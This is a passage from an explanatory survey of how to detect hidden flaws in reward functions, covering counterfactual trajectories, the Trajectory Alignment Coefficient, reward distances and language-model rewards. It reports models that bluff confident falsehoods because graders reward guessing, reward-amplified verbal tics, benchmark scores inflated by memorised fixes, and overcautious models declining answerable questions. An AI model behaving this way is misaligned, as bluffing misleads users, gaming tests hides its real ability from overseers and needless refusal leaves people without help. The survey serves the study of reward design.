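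Chance causes the most trouble, because hindsight can make a sensible action look wasteful. For example, a car might brake for a pedestrian who then stays at the kerb. Braking lowers the designed return by 2 points. In the edited run, the car drives on and the pedestrian still stays put, so the return is 2 points higher, and a passenger comparing the recordings may well prefer that run. The designer concludes that the learner failed. But if one pedestrian in a hundred steps out and hitting one lowers the return by 1,000 points, driving on loses 10 points on average, so braking was the right decision.

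In a random environment, the designer needs to edit the agent's policy as well as the single observed trajectory. The designer runs the trained policy and a copy without the suspect habit many times each, compares their expected returns under the designed reward, and asks people which set of outcomes they prefer.

ACTER, Gajcin and Dusparic's method, tests its edits in a similar way. Given a run that ended in failure, it uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for small changes to the last few actions that would have prevented the failure. It replays each candidate first under the original random conditions, then under others. For instance, if a tomato plant dies, ACTER tries giving it more water in the same sunny weather and then in different weather.

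For 89 percent of a trained highway agent's 247 crashes, ACTER found edits that prevented the crash. On average, these edits also prevented it in about 85 percent of simulations in which the other vehicles behaved differently. ACTER found edits for all 62 plants that died, but Gajcin and Dusparic report a success rate of 0 when the weather differed from that used in the search.

Replaying the original conditions is harder when the designer has only records and no simulator. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) address this with a causal model. They use what happened to infer plausible values for the hidden random factors, then average the outcome of the edited trajectory over those values. They applied the method to records of cognitive behavioural therapy. The result depends on the choice of causal model,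 because models that fit the same probabilities can imply different outcomes for the same edit to a particular run.

### Alternatives that need less suspicion

A designer can only edit out a habit they have noticed, and a subtle loophole may not produce any visible habit. The designer can get trajectories for comparison from other sources without having a hypothesis about what is wrong.

Human demonstrations are the simplest trajectories to compare with the agent's, as with the helicopter pilot, but a person and an agent usually differ in many ways at once. Breaking the returns down by term can help. If a human driver follows the racing line in 54.5 s, the lap's designed return is −60.5, including a centre penalty of 6. The agent's return is −58.5, including a centre penalty of only 3, so the comparison draws attention to that term. Demonstrations are of little use where the agent already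 outperforms every available person, although a person may still do better in particular situations.

Planning algorithms already generate alternative trajectories, so researchers can examine those without constructing their own. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes an agent that simulates several possible futures, predicts the reward of each and acts on the one with the highest total. In one run, an apple was in view but the agent turned round and went the other way. The researchers examined the futures it had rejected and found that some led to the apple. The reward model, a reward function learned from data, had not responded to the apple, so those futures received no extra predicted reward for reaching it.

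A designer can also take trajectories from agents trained on other rewards, even flawed ones, as long as those rewards sometimes lead to behaviour that people prefer. For example, the rally car that Jaritz and colleagues trained without a distance penalty was faster but hit objects four times as often. A designer could take its fast, collision-free stretches and calculate what they would earn under the reward with the penalty. But some of those stretches may have been collision-free only by luck, so the designer would have to rerun them under varied conditions.

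### Generating edits automatically

Programs can produce many more alternatives than people can. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that build them from a user's question, by evolutionary search or by dynamic programming. Tsirtsis and colleagues use dynamic programming to find the best sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average return available from state s in the last r steps with at most c changes. If a is the observed action at that point, then

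h(s, r, c) = max{ R(s, a) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c)], max over b ≠ a of ( R(s, b) + E[h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)] ) }.

At each step, the program either keeps the observed action or uses one change to replace it with a different action b, whichever leads to the higher average return. It works backwards from the last step, which lets it find the best edit without listing every possible sequence.

The search maximises the return it is given, so running it on the designed reward can reveal failures of the learner but not of the reward. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) shows how easily people could misread such a result. It generated deviations from selected runs of trained agents in two standard control tasks, Acrobot and LunarLander. Every deviation from the best Acrobot run took longer than the original, which the paper presents as evidence that the agent had followed the optimal path. This is good evidence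 about the learner if the reward is correct. But every deviation from the racing car's 0.75 m line also has a lower designed return, even though many of those laps are faster, so someone still has to judge the alternatives by the true objective.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate pairs specifically to help people understand a reward function. Each pair consists of a stretch of an observed trajectory and an alternative that starts in the same state, together with the average reward per step of each. The person viewing many such pairs is meant to work out what the reward function encourages and compare it with their own values. Their programs choose the pairs by a weighted sum of six criteria:

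- The two stretches have very different rewards.
- They are otherwise similar.
- The pair differs from those already shown.
- It starts in a state where the policy strongly favours some actions.
- The alternative is one that a policy trained on the reward would be likely to produce, which Wehner and colleagues measure by how much its reward exceeds the original's.
- Both stretches are short.

They compared two ways of searching for alternatives. "Deviate and Continue" makes a few changes to the agent's actions and then lets the trained policy take over. The other method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, to explore many possible sequences of actions and keep the pair with the best score. Tree search scored higher on the criteria but took about 15 s per pair, compared with 5 s for Deviate and Continue.

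The experiment used a simulated burning building in which an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. Wehner and colleagues trained an expert agent, recorded 1,000 of its runs and learned a reward function from them. They then generated 1,000 pairs with each method. They evaluated the pairs with a neural network instead of people. The network learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards of stretches it had not seen, using 46 features of each stretch, such as the time spent using a particular item.

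The network learned most from the pairs that tree search had found and least from randomly generated ones. But the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so it missed much of what the reward function measured. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the pairs help people, and they leave a user study to future work. They tested only one learned reward in one environment. The experiment also didn't measure whether the pairs would help anyone find a flaw, because the network only had to predict the learned reward, not compare it with the true one.

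Two of the criteria would probably steer the search away from subtle loopholes. The search favours pairs with very different rewards, and the network learned more when this criterion had a high weight. But the pair that exposes the centre charge differs by only 1.5 in a return of about 60. The search also favours alternatives that score higher than the original, whereas a faster lap on the racing line scores lower. To find subtle loopholes, a designer would want close alternatives with slightly lower designed returns, and would ask people whether any of them is better. The designer should also compare total returns, because averages ignore length. A three-step route and a six-step route with a reward of −1 per step have the same average, but the longer route's total is 3 lower.

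If a reward function scores camera images, designers can edit the images without changing the behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robots that have to act on a particular object and sometimes act on the wrong one. A learned visual reward gives this failure a higher score than most others because it looks like progress. Training can then make the error more frequent even while the success rate rises. The researchers rendered the scenes again with every object not named in the instruction put back, and scored each run on the new images. With this change, training no longer made the error more common. Checking for high-scoring failures requires only runs of the initial policy, so designers can do it before they train on the reward.

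## Measuring agreement over many trajectories

A single misranked pair of trajectories proves that a reward has a flaw, but a designer choosing between two imperfect rewards also needs to know which agrees with people more often. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure this. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

### Calculating the score

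The designer collects a set of trajectories and asks a person to rank them. The set can include gambles, such as a car that usually arrives but sometimes crashes. The person may skip some comparisons, but the answers must be consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The designer then calculates each item's expected return under the designed reward and ranks the same pairs by those returns.

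A pair is concordant if the two rankings agree on its order and discordant if they disagree. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a form of the rank correlation in the Hungry-Thirsty experiments that adjusts for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

- P is the number of concordant pairs.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs.
- X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal.
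- Y₀ is the number of pairs that only the person ranks as equal.

Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q).

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with Knox's driving example, in which a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth outcome is a car that crashes on one trip in ten and otherwise succeeds, for an expected return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

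If the designer lowers the return for a crash to −90, the gamble's expected return falls to 0, the same as the parked car's. Then P is 5, X₀ is 1 and the score is 5/√(6 × 5), about 0.91. With any larger penalty, the score is 1, but that score covers only the gamble in the sample. If a crash returns −100, driving a car that crashes on one trip in twelve still has a higher expected return than staying parked, since (11/12) × 10 − (1/12) × 100 is about 0.8.

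The score should stay the same when a designer rewrites a reward without changing what it favours. For tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues prove that it does in two cases. In the first, the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each. In the second, the designer adds potential-based shaping, and both members of every pair have the same starting state or the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, some choice of potential will reverse the ranking.

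Adding a constant to every step's reward is unsafe in tasks that do end. Under the true objective of the bicycle problem, the direct route returns 97 in four steps and the side path returns 95 in six. Adding 2 to each step's reward raises these returns to 105 and 107, so the side path becomes the better route.

### Choosing between two rewards

To find out whether the score helps people, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 practitioners who had done reinforcement learning research. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world in which a thirsty agent has to drink before it can eat. Participants studied a "domain expert's" ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. They then compared reward functions two at a time and picked the one they thought better matched the expert's preferences. Everyone did this under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the two reward functions, and in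 the second, they also saw each function's score. The third added a plot with lines connecting each trajectory's position in the expert's ranking to its position in the reward's ranking.

A choice was successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task than agents trained on the other one. After each condition, participants rated their mental workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

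| Condition | Success rate | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With scores | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With scores and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Without the scores, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing (a success rate of about 0.5), although three made no mistakes.

The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's metric, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking a person, so it contained none of the doubts or errors of a human ranking. The score also drew on the same metric that the researchers later used to judge which choice was correct. Participants took roughly half as long with the scores, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time a real expert would need to produce the ranking.

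In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 of their 200 steps without hunger, while agents trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. With differences this large, the study is good evidence that the score helps people avoid rewards that fail badly, but it hardly tests whether they can tell a good reward from a slightly better one.

### Tuning and learning rewards with the score

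A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better clip in each without seeing any numbers. After every change to the weights, all eleven practitioners received the designed returns of the trajectories they had been shown, and six of them also received the score.

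Agents landed on the pad in an average of 63 percent of runs when trained on the final rewards from the group with the score, and 20 percent when trained on those from the other group (p = 0.042). The group with the score also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale. But tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 rounds of adjustment with the score and 50 without it.

In the individual results, the score was only loosely connected with performance. The three rewards with scores below 0.5 led to no landings on the pad, and the two with the highest scores, 0.76 and 0.81, led to landings in at least 99 percent of runs. Among the other six, there was little relationship between the score and how often the agent landed on the pad.

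| Score of the final reward | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 17% | 60% |

The rewards that scored 0.62 and 0.68 both gave 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash. The second also deducted 0.1 per step for each engine that was firing. If one engine fires for 200 steps of a descent, the deductions add up to 20, as much as the difference between landing and crashing. That may be why its agents never reached the pad, though the two rewards also differed in other ways.

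Muslimani and colleagues then had a program learn rewards that maximise the score. The score itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, so gradient-based training cannot improve it gradually. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, averages the following quantity over all pairs:

y · tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

Here y is 1 if the person prefers trajectory τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂, G is the return under the learned reward, and α sets how sharply the function rises from −1 to 1. As α grows, the average approaches the original score for pairs without ties.

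The usual training method minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that keeps growing as the learned reward becomes more confidently wrong about a pair. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little effect on training. This is useful if the person mislabelled the pair.

Soft-TAC helped most in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn a single weight, on the reward for progress along the track. Cars trained with the default weight of 1 averaged 276.0 s per lap. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 and an average of 277.7 s, while Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7 and an average of 270.7 s. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was not statistically significant, and both methods did worse than the reward functions supplied with the simulators.

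The default racing reward may have contained a subtle loophole. Cars trained on it were slightly faster than the game's built-in drivers, so they would have looked competent. But increasing the weight on progress cut the average lap time by more than 5 s and reduced the average number of incomplete laps from 5 to about 1 across 552 cars. The larger weight may also have made learning easier, so the loophole may not account for the whole 5 s.

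Soft-TAC's tolerance of labelling errors could also be a disadvantage. If only a few pairs expose a flaw and the reward model lacks the inputs needed to fit them, training will treat them like labelling errors. Muslimani and colleagues prove that certain kinds of labelling error do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, but the proof assumes that the model can represent a reward that fits every correct label.

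### A high score with the wrong winner

Twelve trajectories make 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs. If a reward ranks them as a person would but swaps the top two, 65 pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so the score is (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97. But a perfectly trained agent that could produce any of the 12 trajectories would choose the one the person ranked second. If the reward swaps the bottom two instead, the score is the same, and the agent would still choose the best one.

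A low score can be equally misleading. Suppose a reward puts the best trajectory first and reverses the order of the other 11. Only the 11 pairs that include the best trajectory are concordant, so the score is (11 − 55)/66, or −0.67, even though the same agent would still choose the best trajectory.

In the lap example with a centre charge of 4 per metre, suppose the sample consists of the 54 s lap on the racing line, the agent's own 55.5 s lap and ten laps slower than a minute. The reward ranks the first two in the wrong order, as the edited lap showed, and ranks the ten slower laps below both. If it also ranks those ten correctly among themselves, it scores 0.97, even though the flaw adds 1.5 s to every lap.

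Other samples give the same reward very different scores. On seven laps at equal intervals from the centre to the racing line, the reward ranks nine pairs correctly, nine incorrectly and ties three, so it scores 0. On only the four laps from the centre to 0.75 m, it ranks every pair correctly and scores 1. A car starting in the centre would drive these four laps as it learned from this reward, so a designer who samples only from the car's training runs is likely to get a high score.

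Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample because a narrow one can miss reward flaws that appear in other kinds of behaviour. But variety can also hide a subtle loophole, because every crash or spin the designer adds creates more pairs that even a flawed reward ranks correctly, which raises the average agreement.

Their own sample of 12 came from partially trained agents, which spent between 1 and 90 steps without hunger. The best policy averages about 96. A reward could therefore have scored perfectly even if it misranked behaviour better than any in the sample. The food and water were also in neighbouring corners, the easy layout in which many flawed rewards had passed in the earlier Hungry-Thirsty study.

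A larger sample makes the score more stable. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for samples of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. But all the samples came from partially trained agents, so these correlations do not show that any sample contained the best behaviour. If 1 percent of the trajectories in a pool are better than what the agent usually does, a random sample of 12 has about an 11 percent chance of including one.

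To find a subtle loophole, a designer should therefore add trajectories that may be better than the agent's own, such as human demonstrations and edited runs, and examine each discordant pair. The most important pairs include the trajectory with the highest designed return. If people prefer another trajectory that the agent could reliably produce, the reward has a flaw that matters, whatever the score. Two participants in the first study disliked the score without the plot because it gave them too little detail. Another liked the plot because it showed exactly which trajectories were out of order.

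### Good rankings and slow learning

A model that ranks trajectories accurately can still provide a reward that helps a learner little. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to watch a robot and estimate its progress through a task from 0 to 1. The robot receives changes in this estimate as shaping rewards, in addition to a reward for success.

The experiment compared several ways of training such a model. One variant, Progress + Preference, had two outputs, or heads, on a shared network. The preference head took two whole trajectories and picked the better one. The progress head estimated progress at individual moments, and only this head supplied the reward.

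The preference head chose the successful trajectory over the failed one in 95.0 percent of new pairs, averaged over ten tasks. But robots trained with the progress head's rewards had an average success rate of only 19.4 percent over the course of training. With a variant that had never learned to compare trajectories, the rate was 19.6 percent. With a third variant, Progress + Relation, it was 36.7 percent. This variant learned from comparisons between moments in the same run, for example that a robot has made less progress after dropping a cup than just before. The final Event2Reward model uses this kind of training and has no preference head.

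These figures come from four simulated tasks with five training runs each, and individual runs varied widely. They do not show that an accurate ranking failed as a reward, because the agent never trained on the output of the head that ranked accurately. A designer scoring a learned reward should calculate the score from the output that the agent trains on.

Even then, the score would not have predicted which variant led to faster learning. Nie and colleagues used potential-based shaping and set the potential to zero at the end of each run. All the variants therefore rank complete runs from the same starting state exactly as the success reward alone does, so they have the same Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on those runs. Yet their average success rates ranged from 8.3 to 36.7 percent. These differences come from imperfect learning, whereas the coefficient concerns the loss from a flawed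 reward.

The slowest variant learned only from comparisons between moments. When a robot lost progress, this variant's estimate correctly fell more often than any other variant's. But its estimates changed by only about 0.002 on average within a run, which was probably too little to guide the robot.

### Distances between two reward functions

Researchers have also developed measures that compare two reward functions directly, one transition at a time. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It begins by removing potential-based shaping from each reward function R:

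C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the random draws. If shaping raises the potential of state s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant.

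EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a broad set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and potential-based shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the performance lost. If R is the correct reward, the loss from optimising the other one instead is at most

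16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the correct rewards. K measures how well the designer's set of transitions covers what the best policies do. No transition may be more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as it is in the designer's set. The guarantee holds even in environments where nobody has trained an agent, as long as the set covers them adequately.

The limit is too loose to rule out a subtle loophole in practice. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. Even if K and ‖R‖ are both 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 requires a distance of at most 0.00125, which corresponds to a correlation of at least about 0.999997. K can also be much larger than 1. With a uniform set of transitions, it can be as large as the number of states squared, multiplied by the number of actions, which is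 24,576 for the small version of Hungry-Thirsty.

A large distance does not prove that a flaw is harmful either. Gleave and colleagues point out that if an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies have the same expected return, so even a completely wrong reward does not lower it.

EPIC's random draws include transitions that could never happen, such as a car jumping across town in one step, and a reward learned from data may have arbitrary values for them. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022) addressed this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to average over next states that could plausibly occur. Like EPIC, DARD gives the same result whatever potential-based shaping a designer adds, but its model must be reasonably accurate.

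Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) developed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances between reward functions in a given environment. These distances ignore shaping and any change in how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the average the same. They then rescale both rewards to a standard size and measure the distance between them. A small STARC distance limits how much the true return can fall when an agent switches to a policy with a higher designed return. A large distance guarantees that some such switch would greatly reduce the true return, though training may not lead to it.

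All three distances compare a reward function with a second one. They can reveal an unknown flaw only if the second function is correct, and designers who had a correct reward could train on it or use it to score their agents. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a correct reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only human rankings, although it can also compare two reward functions.

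The distances are more useful when designers have kept the true reward separate from their shaping, as Knox recommends, because they can then measure how far the shaping moves the combined reward from the true one. Benchmark developers can also build a good stand-in for a true reward that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, any other reward is at most ε farther from the true reward than from the stand-in.

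When no correct reward exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and looking for clusters. They consider a large cluster more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar rewards. This reasoning is weaker for hand-written rewards, since designers often share habits. If five teams all penalise distance from the centre of the road, their rewards may cluster tightly and share the same loophole.

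## Hidden flaws in the rewards used to train language models

Most of the rewards discussed so far are short formulas, so a designer who suspects a centre penalty can look for it in the code. The rewards used to train language models are harder to inspect because another neural network often produces them. They also score text, which can read well even when it is not what people wanted.

### How reward models and graders score text

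A language model in training receives a prompt x and writes a response y, which serves as the trajectory. The designed reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, so the designed return is a single number, R(x, y).

That number can come from a reward model. Developers typically make one by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) until its scores match people's comparisons of responses. They use reward models to train other models, to pick the best of several responses and to evaluate finished systems. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call reward models black boxes because it is often unclear what they actually reward.

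The other source is an automatic grader, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on code. Researchers call training on such grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Anyone can read the grader's rule, but the rule covers only the outcome. A grader that checks only the last line of a mathematical solution gives the same reward for a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

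### A growing number of goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company traced this habit to a reward.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase did not look especially alarming, because the words were still rare and one "little goblin" in an answer does no harm.

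Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Its instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained part of the difference, but they could not easily explain why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying it.

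The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words. This percentage is a share of datasets, not of outputs, and it does not measure how much higher the scores were.

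Like the edited-trajectory test, the comparison uses two outputs for the same task. But neither output was an edited copy of the other, so they could differ in more than the creature words. A response that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness.

Training can turn a slight preference into a habit because it applies the preference repeatedly. Suppose one response in a thousand mentions a goblin, and each round of training makes such responses 20 percent more common. About six responses in a thousand will mention one after ten rounds, and about 38 after twenty.

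The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that the mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. It concluded that the style had probably transferred from responses given with the instructions to those given without them.

The habit could also spread through reused outputs. Developers often collect a model's responses and use them as examples for a model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If some of those responses mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to write about goblins, and the next collection contains more of them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

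OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions dropped in GPT-5.4. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality but had started training before anyone found the cause.

OpenAI's findings are good evidence of a reward error that its designers had not noticed, but not of a loss in task performance. OpenAI published no figures on whether the answers became less accurate or less useful, and described the habit as delightful or annoying depending on the person. It also reported no experiment that trained otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

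### Grading that rewards guessing

Many automatic graders give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, it earns p on average by answering:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models produce confident falsehoods. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even a blind guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

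The resulting flaw fits the definition of a subtle loophole. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits what it does not know, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores 76 on average and looks better, but it also gives 24 wrong answers. For a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a correct one, guessing lowers the model's value from 70 to 52 (76 − 24), so the flawed grading causes a loss of 18.

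The repair is a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering pay only when confidence exceeds a chosen threshold t, the designer sets

k = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect. If it earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering gives a higher expected score only when p is above 0.75.

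Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a falsehood. They propose that mainstream benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the threshold in the instructions, so that developers have no incentive to build models that bluff.

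They also show that a model would make errors after its initial training on a large body of text, even if that text contained no errors. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They argue that grading is why later training fails to replace those errors with "I don't know".

#### Training with a penalty

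Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether announcing a penalty would be enough. They told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to decline. The models typically declined fewer than 1 percent of the questions and got more than 10 percent wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed either rate. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers nine questions in ten correctly and the other wrongly scores an average of −9.1 per question, compared with 0 for declining every question.

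They then included the penalty in the training reward. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with different penalties on a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point. The larger penalty removed more errors, but the model also declined many questions that it would probably have answered correctly.

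Which model is best depends on how much an error harms the user. If an error subtracts 1 point, the model trained with that penalty is worth about 81 points per 100 questions, compared with 77 for the model trained without a penalty and 60 for the most cautious one. If an error subtracts 10 points, the most cautious model is worth about 35 points, the model trained with a penalty of 1 is worth 25, and the model trained without a penalty is worth −25. A penalty that is too high for the model's users therefore creates a subtle loophole. Each refusal sounds suitably modest, but the most cautious model loses about 21 points by declining a third of the questions when an error subtracts only 1 point.

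Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles, where its behaviour changed more sharply. Without a penalty, it got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2 percent wrong and declined 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle, like the car that learns to stay parked when the penalty for crashing is too high. With a penalty of 10, it almost did the same, declining 97 percent of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10 percent by step 300.

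A fixed penalty produces a model with one fixed threshold, which may not suit every user. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model that was given the penalty in each question, but the model responded only weakly to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) introduces a training method meant to give users finer control over the threshold, and reports that it largely preserves the model's general abilities.

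Using the threshold also requires the model to judge its own chances of being right. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents and found an average gap of 0.318 between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of overconfidence. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Suppose a model puts its chance of being right at 90 percent when the true chance is 60 percent. With a threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3, it answers, and its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Training on the actual penalties can correct some of this, but if the penalty is stated only in the instructions, the model still relies on its mistaken confidence.

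*CalibraRL* also found that models sometimes answered "I don't know" to questions they often got right on other attempts. It recommends basing the reward for declining on how well the model does on each question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for admitting ignorance significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

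### Tests that reject correct solutions

A grader can also fail to reward work that deserves it. The best-documented example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Developers use it to evaluate models, but they also use the same kind of tests as rewards when they train models to write code.

Each problem consists of a description of a bug and the software as it was before a human programmer fixed it. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests, which the original project's programmers wrote to check their own solution. The model's fix is accepted only if it passes every test.

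OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

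In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular implementation. For example, one problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but the problem description never mentions that name. A correct solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

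Another 18.8 percent had tests that were too broad, because they checked for work the description did not request. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The description mentioned only the third, but the tests covered all three, so models often repaired the described fault and still failed. The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems.

These percentages apply to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so they cannot be extended to all 500. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6 percent. The leading score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier.

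The faulty tests favoured memory over programming skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

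Such tests could produce subtle loopholes if used as training rewards. A test that is too narrow gives 0 to a good solution with an unexpected function name, so the model misses a chance to learn from it. A test that is too wide could teach a model to make changes that nobody requested, since extra changes sometimes earn the reward and rarely lose it. The model would still look competent, but its users would have more unrequested code to review. OpenAI's audit did not test whether training has this effect.

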